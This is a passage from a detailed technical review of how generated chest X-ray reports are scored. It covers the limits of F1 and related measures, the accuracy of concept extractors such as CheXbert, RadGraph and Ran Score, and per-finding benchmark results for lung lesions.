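Powers came across this problem in software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always answers "noun" gets a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, for an F1 of about 0.95. Developers had found that they could raise their scores by having a program guess instead of analysing the sentence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives a medical example with eleven prediction models, one of them labelled the true model. At a probability cut-off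 of 0.5, the true model classifies 74% of cases correctly and has an F1 of 0.437. Another model classifies only 41% correctly but has a higher F1, 0.500.

### Correct negatives and missing scores

The overcalling system had 81 false alarms, but the F1 formula doesn't include the number of X-rays without a mass, so the system's F1 is 0.643 whether there were 90 of them or 9,910. If there were 90, the system reported a mass on nine out of ten, the same rate as on X-rays that had one, so its reports contain no information about masses. If there were 9,910, it gave a false alarm on fewer than one in a hundred, and a radiologist might find it very useful.

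F1 ignores true negatives, which was harmless in document search. Christen and colleagues think F1 is suitable only where nobody is interested in the negative class, but it matters to people without cancer that they are correctly cleared.

Because F1 leaves out true negatives, it is also sometimes undefined. If neither the generated report nor the reference report affirms a concept, TP, FP and FN are all zero and F1 is 0/0. This happens with rare concepts in small test sets, and with normal X-rays when researchers compute F1 report by report. Researchers then have to choose how to score these cases. Opitz and Burst set F1 to 0, which would count a report that correctly affirms nothing as a total failure. Other options are to set it to 1, which gives that report a perfect score, or to drop the case.

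The choice of how to score empty cases can matter more than the difference between two systems. Suppose 250 of 1,000 X-rays are normal and their generated reports correctly affirm no findings, while the other 750 reports have an average F1 of 0.6. The overall mean is 0.45 if the empty cases count as 0, 0.70 if they count as 1, and 0.60 if they are excluded. A "no finding" label avoids the problem for normal X-rays if the extractor assigns it correctly. Researchers don't always report such choices. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* describes an informal survey of dozens of machine-learning articles that computed the F-measure in different ways under cross-validation (repeated testing on different parts of a data set), mostly without specifying how.

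### Twenty masses are very few

Even a separate score for masses may not settle much. In the example with 1,000 reports, the updated system found 4 of 20 masses, a recall of 20%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval for a share p observed in n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 4 out of 20, the interval runs from about 8% to 42%. For 16 out of 20, it runs from 58% to 92%, so the update clearly did damage. But a competitor that found 9 of the 20 would have an interval from 26% to 66%, so nobody could say with much confidence which of the two was better at finding masses.

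With ten times as many masses, 40 found out of 200, the interval narrows to 15–26%. At a prevalence of 2%, a test set would need 10,000 reports to include 200 masses, about three times the size of the official MIMIC-CXR test set. The formula also assumes independent cases, but many studies in that test set come from the same patients. A system that misses a nodule on one X-ray will probably miss it on the same patient's next one, so the real uncertainty is larger.

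A few X-rays can noticeably change a macro-average, which weakens the case for using one. If the updated system had found masses in 8 X-rays instead of 4, its F1 for masses would have been 0.552 instead of 0.320, and its macro-average over three concepts would have risen by 0.08. Published differences between report generators are often smaller than that.

### Giving recall more weight

Van Rijsbergen's formula already had a way of breaking the tie between the overcalling and the undercalling system. It has a parameter, β, for how much more a user cares about recall than about precision:

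Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

In counts, this is

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

F1 is the Fβ measure with β = 1. With β = 2, the usual choice when misses are the main concern, each false negative counts four times as much in the denominator as a false positive. The overcalling system then scores 405/522, or 0.776, and the undercalling system scores 225/410, or 0.549.

The table in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* gives enough data to recompute the Edinburgh scores. The last three columns here are calculated from that table's precision and recall, assuming both come from pooled counts.

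| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| XCBs | 0.598 | 0.854 | 0.636 | 0.703 | 0.787 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.625 | 0.527 | 0.456 |

(Copies of the paper differ. This one has a table in which F1 does follow from precision and recall, though its text still gives the higher values, and it puts the precision of XCBs at 0.598 instead of 0.588.)

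CXR-LLaVA does much worse on F2. It trails XCBs by 0.33, compared with 0.18 on F1, and its score of 0.456 is far below the 0.658 in the paper's text. On F0.5, which favours precision, the two models are almost level, and with β below about 0.47 CXR-LLaVA would rank second.

Researchers have to decide which column to use by weighing harms, because no calculation can settle it. A missed mass may mean that a patient learns of a cancer a year late. A false alarm usually means a CT scan, some radiation and a few anxious weeks, and the scan takes a slot from another patient. Choosing β means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed finding, and a screening programme and an intensive-care ward could reasonably choose differently for the same report generator. Researchers who leave β at 1 are also making this choice, though they rarely defend it.

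In the 2024 Edinburgh paper, Rafferty and colleagues preferred a decision tree (precision 0.824, recall 0.700) to a support vector machine, another standard classifier (precision 0.529, recall 0.829), when both used the original 28 phrases. They wrote that they valued precision over recall because they were more interested in identifying cancer. But recall is the share of cancers that a system identifies, so their reason favours recall. The decision tree has the higher F1, 0.757 against 0.646. F2, which gives recall more weight than precision, is higher for the support vector machine, 0.745 against 0.722.

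F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does, so a program that always reports the finding scores higher on it. Half of the scans in the same study were cancerous, and on such a set a program that always answers "cancer" has an F2 of 0.833, well above both classifiers. F2 is therefore safest on a set where the finding is about as rare as in practice. It also varies with prevalence, though less than F1. The system with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 has an F2 of 0.825 when half the X-rays show a mass and 0.552 when 2% do. Empty cases cause the same problem as with F1.

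### Other remedies

Another approach is to fix precision and compare recall. A hospital might require that at least half of all reported masses be real, and then ask which system finds the most. This puts the value judgement in terms that a clinician can discuss. It works well for a classifier that gives each X-ray a probability, because researchers can move the cut-off until precision reaches the required level. A report generator has no such cut-off, because its text either mentions a mass or doesn't. The undercalling system has a recall of 0.5 at a precision of 0.9, but nobody knows what its recall would be at a precision of 0.5, so this method can't compare it with the overcalling system. Researchers could generate many drafts for each X-ray and count how many mention a mass, but that wouldn't test the single report that a doctor reads.

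Christen and colleagues also describe F\*, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It is easier to interpret than F1 because it is the share of cases where both reports affirm the finding, among those where at least one does. But it always ranks systems in the same order as F1, and it gives the overcalling and undercalling systems the same score, 0.474.

The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts:

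(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. For the two systems with 90 masses, it depends heavily on the size of the test set.

| | 180 X-rays in the set | 10,000 X-rays in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Overcalling system | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Undercalling system | 0.496 | 0.669 |

In the small set, the coefficient shows that the overcalling system does no better than guessing, which F1 can't show. In the large set, the two systems again score almost the same. As true negatives accumulate, the coefficient approaches √(P × R), which treats precision and recall symmetrically, as F1 does. It therefore does almost nothing about the problem of misses for a rare finding such as a mass. The coefficient also varies with prevalence. The system with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 scores 0.759 when half the X-rays show a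 mass and 0.426 when 2% do.

Powers prefers informedness, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It doesn't change with prevalence, and guessing always scores 0. In the set of 10,000 X-rays, the overcalling system scores 0.892 and the undercalling one 0.499. But informedness also has a hidden trade-off between masses found and false alarms, set by the number of X-rays without a mass divided by the number with one. Here that is 9,910 / 90, so finding one more mass offsets 110 more false alarms, a trade-off radiologists would probably reject.

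A table of results for each concept is the simplest remedy and perhaps the most useful. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives recommendations for validating image analysis, which an international consortium of 73 experts developed over several rounds of surveys. It warns that a score covering all classes can hide poor performance on single ones, and recommends checking each class separately and using several measures with different strengths. If the table gives the raw counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each concept, readers can work out recall, an interval or an Fβ for any β. However, a table with 14 or 55 rows doesn't show which system is best overall. Readers may also pick the row that suits them, and with so many rows some differences will arise by chance.

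When some errors are worse than others, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost, which multiplies the number of each kind of error by a weight and sums the results. If a missed mass has w times the weight of a false alarm, the expected cost is 9w + 81 for the overcalling system and 45w + 5 for the undercalling one. The two are equal at w = 2.11, the same rate that the tie in F1 implied. Anyone who thinks a missed mass is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer the overcalling system. At w = 10, its expected cost is 171, compared with 455 for the undercalling system.

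Weights can also differ between concepts. If every count for masses had ten times the weight of a count for effusions or enlarged hearts, the update that lost 12 masses would have lowered the micro-average from 0.800 to 0.711. Agreeing on the weights is difficult. A 4 cm mass and a 5 mm nodule hardly deserve the same weight, and a new nodule deserves more than one that was already there five years ago, but a concept list doesn't show whether a nodule is new. Some newer scores grade errors by clinical significance instead of using fixed weights for each concept.

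### Where F1 works well

F1 has advantages over simpler measures such as accuracy and recall. In the example with 1,000 reports and three concepts, a system that writes empty reports has an accuracy of 81%, and one that affirms all three findings every time has perfect recall. Their F1 scores are 0 and 0.319, and the second system's F1 for masses alone is 0.039. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) also includes an example with very unequal classes in which both F1 and the Matthews coefficient reveal a useless prediction.

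Many of the objections also weaken when researchers compare systems on the same test set with the same concept list and extractor, because prevalence and the convention for empty cases are then the same for every system. Anyone who has the precision and recall can recompute F1 by hand, and doing so revealed the inconsistency in the Edinburgh figures.

Powers says F1 is never the best measure, but he concedes that the error is sometimes small. The error disappears when a system affirms a finding exactly as often as the reference reports do, because precision, recall and F1 are then equal. Dividing recall by precision shows how far a system is from that point, because it gives the number of findings the system affirmed for each one in the reference reports. Again assuming pooled counts, this ratio is 1.14 for XpertXAI, 1.43 for XCBs and 0.59 for CXR-LLaVA. XCBs named far too many concepts and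 CXR-LLaVA far too few, so F1 is least informative for comparing those two.

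## How well the concept lists and extractors themselves hold up

F1 does not account for errors in the counts of matches and misses. A program produces those counts by reading two reports, and it can misread either one. Before using the program to score a report generator, researchers can test it by comparing its labels with those radiologists assign by hand to a sample of reports.

### Four ways to read one sentence

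Take the sentence "No pleural effusion, but cannot exclude a small nodule in the right lung." It denies one finding and hedges on another.

The simplest extractor searches for listed words and looks nearby for a negation. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes one that checks up to 50 characters on each side of a keyword for negating or hedging words. In the sample sentence, "No" and "cannot exclude" are each within 50 characters of both "effusion" and "nodule". The program therefore finds a negation and a hedge for each keyword, and its output depends on which takes priority.

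The CheXpert labeler, which Irvin and colleagues built, uses grammar to avoid this. A parser first works out how the words in the sentence depend on each other, so "No" attaches to the effusion alone. The labeler then checks each mention against rules for some hedges, then negations, then the remaining hedges. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Here the effusion matches a negation rule and is labeled negative. The nodule, which belongs to the concept "lung lesion", matches the hedge "cannot exclude" in the first round and is labeled uncertain. If the negation rules came first, the word "exclude" would make it negative.

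Such rules cover only the wordings their writers anticipated. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, found that the rule-based labeler missed the hedge in "cannot be entirely excluded", overlooked a "mildly enlarged heart", and marked a fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture".

Their own extractor, CheXbert, is a neural network with about 110 million parameters. It takes the whole report as input and labels each concept positive, negative, uncertain or blank, except that "no finding" can only be positive or blank. Smit and colleagues trained it first on about 190,000 reports labelled by the CheXpert labeler, then on 1,000 labelled by radiologists. They also translated those 1,000 reports into German and back to train the network on more wordings of the same findings, such as "broken ribs" for "rib fracture". On the sample sentence, it should give the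 same labels as the rules. It is more accurate on unusual wordings, but its labels can't be traced to explicit rules.

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, use a network that marks words as anatomy or observations instead of relying on a list of diseases. It classifies each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent, and links words by three relations: "located at", "modify" and "suggestive of". In the sample sentence, "effusion" is a definitely absent observation located at "pleural", and "nodule" is an uncertain one located at "lung". "Small" modifies "nodule", and "right" modifies "lung". A score can then measure how many of these words and links the generated report shares with the reference report. Xu and colleagues warn that published versions of the score differ in what has to match, so two RadGraph scores may not be comparable.

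To extract concepts from a report, a large language model needs only a prompt that lists them, often with synonyms and worked examples. In Zhang and colleagues' Ran Score, the model has to mark the nodule in "cannot exclude a small nodule" as either present or absent. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also allows "unclear".

### "Possible", "cannot exclude" and silence

The extractors differ most on findings that a radiologist neither affirms nor denies.

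| Extractor | "Possible nodule" | "Cannot exclude a nodule" | Nodule not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list with negation rules only | present | absent if "exclude" counts as a negation, otherwise present | absent |
| CheXpert labeler and CheXbert | uncertain | uncertain | blank |
| RadGraph | uncertain observation | uncertain observation | no entry |
| Language model in Ran Score | present or absent | present or absent | absent |
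| Language model in CLEAR | positive, unclear or negative, by how likely it sounds | the same | no separate label |

To compute F1, researchers have to count each uncertain label as present or absent, or drop the case. Suppose radiologists affirm a nodule in 100 reports and write "possible nodule" in another 100. A report generator affirms a nodule in 60 cases from the first group, 20 from the second, and no others.

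| Hedged cases in the reference reports | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| count as absent | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| count as present | 80 | 0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.571 |
| drop out | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.750 |

The same reports score from 0.571 to 0.750. If hedged cases count as absent, the generator gets 20 false positives for nodules that the radiologist also suspected, and no penalty for omitting the other 80.

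Real data show an effect of similar size. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) compared labels extracted from reports with labels that radiologists assigned from the images. For atelectasis, the CheXpert labeler had an F1 of 0.30 when uncertain labels counted as absent and 0.51 when they counted as present. CheXbert had the same two scores.

The choice matters more for some findings than for others. In the Stanford reports that Irvin and colleagues labelled, 15.7% hedge on atelectasis and 15.6% affirm it. For pneumonia, hedges are more than three times as common as affirmations (8.3% against 2.4%). For lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, hedges are much rarer than affirmations (0.6% against 3.7%), so the choice affects them less than most findings.

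The uncertain label also includes statements that aren't really hedges. Irvin and colleagues assign it to "heart size is stable" because the sentence doesn't say whether the heart was enlarged before. Conversely, *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) notes that rule-based labelers detect only explicit markers of uncertainty, such as "possibly", and often miss uncertainty that a reader would infer from a medical opinion or a remark about causes.

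*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends keeping uncertain findings as a separate class. That would be closer to what radiologists write, but extractors perform worst on this class. On MIMIC-CXR reports, Jain and colleagues' network had an F1 of 0.922 for definitely present observations and 0.700 for uncertain ones. Two radiologists who labelled the same Stanford reports also agreed less on uncertain observations, with an F1 between their labels of 0.757, compared with 0.917 for definitely present ones.

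### Tests concept by concept

Average scores hide large differences between concepts. The table shows two tests against radiologists' labels. Irvin and colleagues measured whether the CheXpert labeler detected any mention of a concept in 1,000 Stanford reports, whether positive, negative or uncertain. Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports with a stricter measure. They calculated F1 separately for each of those three labels, then averaged the scores, weighted by how often each label occurred.

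| Concept | CheXpert labeler, any mention | CheXbert, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.996 | 0.919 |
| Pneumonia | 0.992 | 0.835 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.973 | 0.815 |
| Lung lesion | 0.896 | 0.664 |
| Other pleural abnormality | 0.850 | 0.534 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.948 | 0.798 |

"Lung lesion", the concept that matters most for cancer, is near the bottom in both columns. CheXbert's score of 0.664 is based on few cases, with a confidence interval from 0.550 to 0.771. CheXbert, which replaces the CheXpert labeler's rules with a neural network, scored 0.055 higher than that labeler on average but 0.019 lower on lung lesions, though the lung lesion difference is well within chance.

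Smit and colleagues also compared one radiologist's labels with another's and got an average of 0.805, barely above CheXbert's 0.798. They read this as a sign that CheXbert is close to the best achievable result, but it may also mean that the reference labels are noisy. When Jiang and colleagues reviewed the same reports with a radiologist, they found that the original labels left out some conditions the reports mentioned and did not clearly distinguish "negative" from "not mentioned".

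Two later comparisons disagree about whether general language models are better. *ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of hand-labelled reports: 685 of the 687 above, another 350 from MIMIC-CXR labelled under a different scheme, and 200 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scores are micro-averaged F1, in per cent, for findings that are present.

| Extractor | 685 MIMIC-CXR reports | 350 MIMIC-CXR reports | 200 NIH reports |
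|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| CheXpert labeler | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with one example | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| ChestPheNoT, 3 billion parameters | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

Although Qwen2.5-72B is about ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored higher than CheXbert only on the 350 reports (82.4) and lower on the NIH reports (81.4). ChestPheNoT, a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained largely on CheXbert's labels, quotes the sentence behind each label so that a person can check it. Neither CheXbert nor the CheXpert labeler does this.

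Jiang and colleagues tested extractors on 100 MIMIC-CXR reports that three radiologists had labelled from scratch, where language models did better. On positive findings, GPT-4o's macro F1 over 13 concepts was 0.805, against 0.695 for CheXbert. The micro-averages were much closer (0.934 and 0.897), so most of the gain came from rarer concepts. GPT-4o was worse than CheXbert at recognising negative findings (0.815 against 0.952), but Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and five worked examples beat CheXbert on all six measures. The labels in this test are probably more reliable than those in the set of 685, since three radiologists made them, but 100 reports contain few examples of a rare finding.

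Small error rates for single findings also add up over a whole report. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* compared two automatic labelers on nine findings. The labelers agreed on each finding in 91.5% to 99.8% of reports, but on all nine in only 74.8%. Among reports that described at least one finding as present or uncertain, they agreed on all nine in 53.7%.

### Ran Score's extractor

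Zhang and colleagues report the highest published extraction figures. Six chest radiologists independently labelled 300 English reports from MIMIC-CXR and 150 Chinese reports, and a label counted if at least four agreed. The researchers ran their extractor, Qwen3-14B, on the 300 English reports, reviewed its errors with radiologists, and added synonyms, clarifications and examples to the prompt. They repeated this until the model reached their accuracy target. Average F1 over the 21 labels rose from 0.753 to 0.956.

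The results for pneumothorax show how misleading accuracy can be. Before the revision, accuracy was 98.3% and precision was 100%, but recall was 28.6%. With 300 reports, these figures are possible only if seven reports affirmed a pneumothorax and the model found two of them and made no other mistakes, which makes 295 of 300 answers correct. The reports it missed often described the visible edge of a collapsed lung without using the word "pneumothorax". An older extractor, described by Mostafiz and Ashraf (2018) in *Pathology Extraction from Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports*, also had high precision but low recall, at 90.9% and 28.6% for enlarged hearts.

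The main flaw in the test is that Zhang and colleagues tuned the prompt and measured the improvement on the same 300 reports, as they acknowledge. A prompt with examples chosen to correct particular mistakes will do well on the reports where the model made them. The figures before the revision also imply that the set has only four fractures, so an F1 of 1.000 for fractures means little.

The published figures are also inconsistent, which the paper doesn't discuss. Accuracy, precision and recall together show how many reports contained each finding according to the radiologists. Rewriting a prompt can't change that number, but for several labels the figures from before and after the revision give different numbers.

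| Label | Reports with the finding, before | Reports with the finding, after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 23 | 26 | 0.784 | 0.909 |
| Calcification | 12 | 18 | 0.786 | 0.973 |
| Other pleural abnormality | 10 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.909 |
| Other mediastinal abnormality | 6 | 19 | 0.333 | 0.919 |

Better extraction may not explain the whole rise from 0.753 to 0.956. The radiologists' labels may have changed along with the prompt, or the two rounds may have excluded different uncertain cases.

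The comparison with CheXbert is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 15.7 percentage points, but they took the CheXbert scores from Smit and colleagues, who tested it on different reports and used the weighted F1. Zhang and colleagues also write that the new extractor gains 66.4 points on lung lesions, but in their table 0.664 is CheXbert's score, and the difference between the two extractors is 0.245.

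The Chinese reports are a fairer test because the researchers had fixed the prompt before using them. Accuracy was at least 95% on 16 of the 21 labels and 92.0% on lung lesions, a good result for a prompt written for English reports. However, the table for these reports gives only accuracy, which made the pneumothorax results look so good. Its confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they correspond to 300 reports instead of 150.

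Neither set provides much evidence about hedged findings, because the radiologists' reference labels exclude them. The extractor must still label such findings present or absent when it scores generated reports. The prompt also doesn't work reliably with other models. On the English reports, its accuracy for enlarged hearts was 98.0% with Qwen3-14B and 47.7% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

### How extraction errors change the score

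*RadSEM* (2026) describes a score of this kind as bounded by the coverage and accuracy of its extractor. A simple calculation shows how tight that bound can be. Suppose an extractor catches a nodule in 70% of the reports that affirm one and never invents one. A perfect report generator affirms a nodule whenever the radiologist does, but in different words. If the extractor's misses in the two reports are independent, 1,000 X-rays with a nodule give these counts:

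| | Extractor finds the nodule in the reference report | Extractor misses it there |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds it in the generated report** | 490 (TP) | 210 (FP) |
| **Misses it there** | 210 (FN) | 90 (TN) |

F1 = 980 / (980 + 210 + 210) = 0.70

So a perfect generator scores 0.70. The same holds for any catch rate r, as long as the extractor has no false alarms:

F1 = 2r² / (2r² + 2r(1 − r)) = r

A real generator's F1 falls in proportion. If it affirms half of the nodules and invents none, its true F1 is 0.667, but this extractor would give it 0.467. Its measured precision would be 0.70, although every nodule it reported was real.

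Extraction errors can put generators in the wrong order, because the extractor's errors on a generated report are seldom independent of its errors on the reference. A generated report that repeats the radiologist's phrase will usually get the same label as the reference, whether or not that label is right. A generator that copied the wording every time would score 1. Extraction errors therefore favor generators that match the radiologist's phrasing, which is also the main fault of BLEU.

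False alarms can cancel out in the same way. If both reports contain "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", the CheXpert labeler may find a fracture in each, which counts as a match. If the generated report says the same thing more simply and is labeled correctly, it gets a false negative for a fracture that the reference report ruled out.

For cancer, the extractor errors that matter most are those in the reference report. If the extractor misses a nodule there, F1 doesn't penalize a generator for leaving it out. In the example, the extractor misses 300 of the 1,000 nodules in the reference reports, so a generator could omit all 300 without lowering its score. If the generator does mention one and the extractor misses that wording too, the case becomes a true negative, which F1 ignores. The extractor may miss some wordings every time. An extractor that classifies "apical opacity"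 as "lung opacity" will never count it as a lesion, so the lesion score will exclude every cancer that radiologists describe that way.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ran Score may carry its extractor's biases because it runs the same extractor on both reports. A second extractor from a different family would help expose them. A radiologist could also help by reading a sample of the cases where the extractor found nothing in either report, though this would be expensive.

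### What the list covers, and how finely

Even a perfect extractor would be limited by its list, because a report generator can't lose points for missing a concept that isn't on the list. With the 14-concept list, a report with an unlisted abnormality can also be counted as normal, because under Irvin and colleagues' rule "no finding" is positive if the labeler finds no listed abnormality, certain or uncertain. For example, if a report's only abnormality is a narrowed windpipe, the labeler would mark it "no finding", and a generated report that describes a normal chest would match that label.

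Other findings get labels that fit them badly. Smit and colleagues label "Right hilum appears slightly more prominent" as an enlarged cardiomediastinum. The Edinburgh researchers treated an irregular hilum as a sign of lung cancer, but the 14-concept list puts it under the same label as many changes unrelated to cancer.

Zhang and colleagues extended the usual 14 labels with calcification, cavities, cysts, emphysema, interstitial lung disease, abnormalities of the windpipe and its branches, other mediastinal abnormalities, and abnormal lung vessels. Other lists are much longer. Jain and colleagues mention PadChest, a collection with 174 findings, 19 diagnoses and 104 locations. But longer lists leave fewer examples to test each label.

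The level of detail matters as much as the number of concepts, as the Edinburgh researchers found when they merged their 28 phrases into 6 groups. In *Evaluating Automated Radiology Report Quality Through Fine-Grained Phrasal Grounding of Clinical Findings*, Mahmood, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on generated reports. They wrote each finding as a pattern that records its presence or absence, name, location, side and severity. They could then shorten the patterns to score the same 439 reports at different levels of detail.

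| Report generator | F1, finding only | F1, with location | F1, all details |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGRG | 0.511 | 0.486 | 0.331 |
| XrayGPT | 0.392 | 0.357 | 0.223 |
| In-house system based on GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.367 | 0.242 |

RGRG loses a third of its score when every detail has to match. XrayGPT scores slightly higher than the GPT-4 system when only the finding has to match, but lower when the location has to match too. Neither way of scoring is the correct one, because a doctor needs to know which lung a nodule is in, but a report with the wrong side is still more useful than one that leaves the nodule out. The strictest score gives no credit to either report.

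### CLEAR: labels first, then details

CLEAR scores each finding and its details separately. A language model first labels 13 conditions in each report (the usual 14 without "no finding") as positive, negative or unclear. It then extracts five attributes for every condition that the generated report correctly affirms. Jiang and colleagues developed the attributes with two radiologists.

To prepare training labels, the researchers started from the hand-labelled MIMIC-CXR test set and had GPT-4o label the reports again. Where the old and new labels for a condition differed, a radiologist decided without seeing either label. The original categories were too coarse for the way radiologists express doubt, so the researchers used five, from "confidently absent" to "confidently present", and later merged them into three. To limit the radiologist's workload, they discarded reports with more than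 five disagreements, which probably removed some of the most difficult ones. They trained small models on the remaining 550 reports and used prompts for larger models.

The test set was a separate group of 100 abnormal reports. Three radiologists labelled the conditions independently, settled most differences by majority vote and discussed the rest. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then extracted the attributes, and radiologists rated each answer as incorrect (0), partially correct (0.5) or correct (1).

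| Attribute | Possible answers | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | previous, current | 0.777 | 0.662 |
| Change | improving, stable, worsening, mixed | 0.855 | 0.663 |
| Severity | mild, moderate, severe, mixed | 0.777 | 0.570 |
| Location | phrases from the report | 0.867 | 0.757 |
| Recommendation | phrases from the report | 0.936 | 0.404 |

Several of these attributes matter for a possible cancer. A nodule that has grown since the last X-ray is more worrying than a stable one, and whether anyone follows it up may depend on a recommendation for a CT scan. A list with only "lung lesion" captures none of this. But CLEAR doesn't have an attribute for size in millimetres, and "mild" or "severe" is a poor substitute for a nodule's measurement. Low ratings for first occurrence and severity also mean that some apparent errors in a generated report will be the extractor's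 errors.

The scores from CLEAR's two stages need to be read together, because CLEAR examines details only for conditions that the generated report got right, so a missed nodule doesn't affect the attribute scores. A system that reports only large, obvious masses could describe them well and score very well on location and severity. Its misses would appear only in the first stage, and would be clear there only if the researchers publish the result for lung lesions separately.

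The attributes were validated less independently than the labels. Radiologists produced the reference answers by correcting the two models' output, so an answer that was merely acceptable could become the standard. Jiang and colleagues also report correlations of up to 0.994 between their automatic attribute scores and the radiologists' ratings. That figure can be reproduced from four pairs of averages, for two models on two attributes. It shows that both methods give Llama-3.1-8B low scores for extracting recommendations, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the automatic score is right for a single report.

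### Extraction without a fixed list of diseases

RadGraph and RaTEScore compare whatever medical terms the two reports contain. RaTEScore first identifies these terms and sorts them into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and negated versions of the last two. It then turns each term into a vector, a list of numbers that places terms with similar meanings close together, so "lung" and "pulmonary" nearly match. For every term in one report, it finds the closest term in the other and scores the pair by similarity, with a deduction if their types differ, as when an effusion is present in one report and ruled out in the other. Pairs of abnormalities can weigh more than pairs of normal findings. RaTEScore averages the scores in each direction and combines the two averages the way F1 combines precision and recall.

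This solves some of the problems of fixed lists. A narrowed windpipe counts even if no one listed it in advance, and synonyms don't have to be listed either. RaTEScore also gives credit for correct negatives, which concept F1 ignores. *RadMatch* (2026) makes the related point that a score that extracts only abnormal findings can't detect when a generated report omits an important negative.

Open extraction still depends on its training data. Jain and colleagues trained their network on 500 MIMIC-CXR reports, and its F1 for relations fell from 0.823 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.725 on reports from Stanford. The radiologists' agreement with each other fell even further, from 0.947 to 0.745. They disagreed, for example, on how to label "right greater than left pleural effusions". RaTEScore has no type for uncertain findings, so "possible nodule" has to count as either an abnormality or a negated one.

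Matching by similarity also makes omissions harder to interpret. If a generated report leaves out a nodule, RaTEScore matches the radiologist's "nodule" with the nearest term in the generated report, perhaps "opacity", and usually gives partial credit. Readers can't tell from the final score whether "opacity" described the same spot in vaguer words, which would make partial credit reasonable, or pneumonia in the other lung, which would not.

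Mahmood and colleagues' patterns are a compromise between a short label list and open extraction. They use a vocabulary that clinicians compiled, covering 60 findings in the test reports, and record enough detail to distinguish the left lung from the right. The vocabulary still limits what can be scored, but much less than 14 labels would, and researchers can still compute an F1 for nodules alone. To do that with RaTEScore or RadGraph, they would first have to decide which terms count as a nodule or a mass, which would mean making a concept list again. Open extraction is better for noticing unexpected differences between two reports, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its 200 nodules a report generator missed needs a concept list and an extractor tested on nodules.

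## Benchmark results finding by finding

Researchers usually publish a report generator's concept scores as averages. When they also give scores for individual findings, the score for lung lesions tends to be among the lowest.

### High precision and poor recall in 2019

In 2019, Liu and colleagues trained a report generator with a reward for clinical content. They ran the CheXpert labeler on each generated report and rewarded the generator for every concept on which the report agreed with the radiologist. The reward was the same whether they agreed that a finding was present or that it was absent.

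This table compares versions of the paper's system with two alternatives on MIMIC-CXR. Precision and recall are micro-averaged, and the last column is calculated from them.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the report of the most similar training X-ray | 0.818 | 0.383 | 0.400 | 0.391 |
| TieNet, an earlier generator | 0.848 | 0.473 | 0.355 | 0.406 |
| Liu and colleagues, reward for wording only | 0.834 | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.387 |
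| Liu and colleagues, reward for clinical content only | 0.868 | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.334 |
| Liu and colleagues, both rewards | 0.867 | 0.586 | 0.237 | 0.338 |

The clinical reward produced the highest accuracy and precision, but recall fell by more than a third, to far below what copying another patient's report achieved.

Liu and colleagues blamed the reward, and a short calculation supports them. If a finding is present with probability q, affirming it gives an average reward of q, and not affirming it gives 1 − q. The system therefore maximizes its reward by affirming a finding only when q is above 0.5, and q will seldom be that high for a faint nodule. They added that the right balance between precision and recall depends on the setting. Screening needs high recall, but precision may matter more in intensive care, where doctors order an X-ray because they already suspect something. They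 suggested training for Fβ, or for recall at a fixed precision.

The test set had 2,447 cases with a lung lesion, and both versions trained with the clinical reward had a precision of 0 for this finding, so they correctly reported none of them. TieNet and the version trained only for wording also had a precision of 0, so the reward can't fully explain the failure. A clinician on the team who read a sample of reports also found serious problems with lung lesions in every system's output.

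### Seven generators on 3,000 reports

For Ran Score, Zhang and colleagues ran seven report generators, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on 3,000 MIMIC-CXR studies and compared 21 concepts. The best, LLM-RG4, had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.498 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.333. All seven scored lower on the macro-average, which suggests they did worse on rarer concepts.

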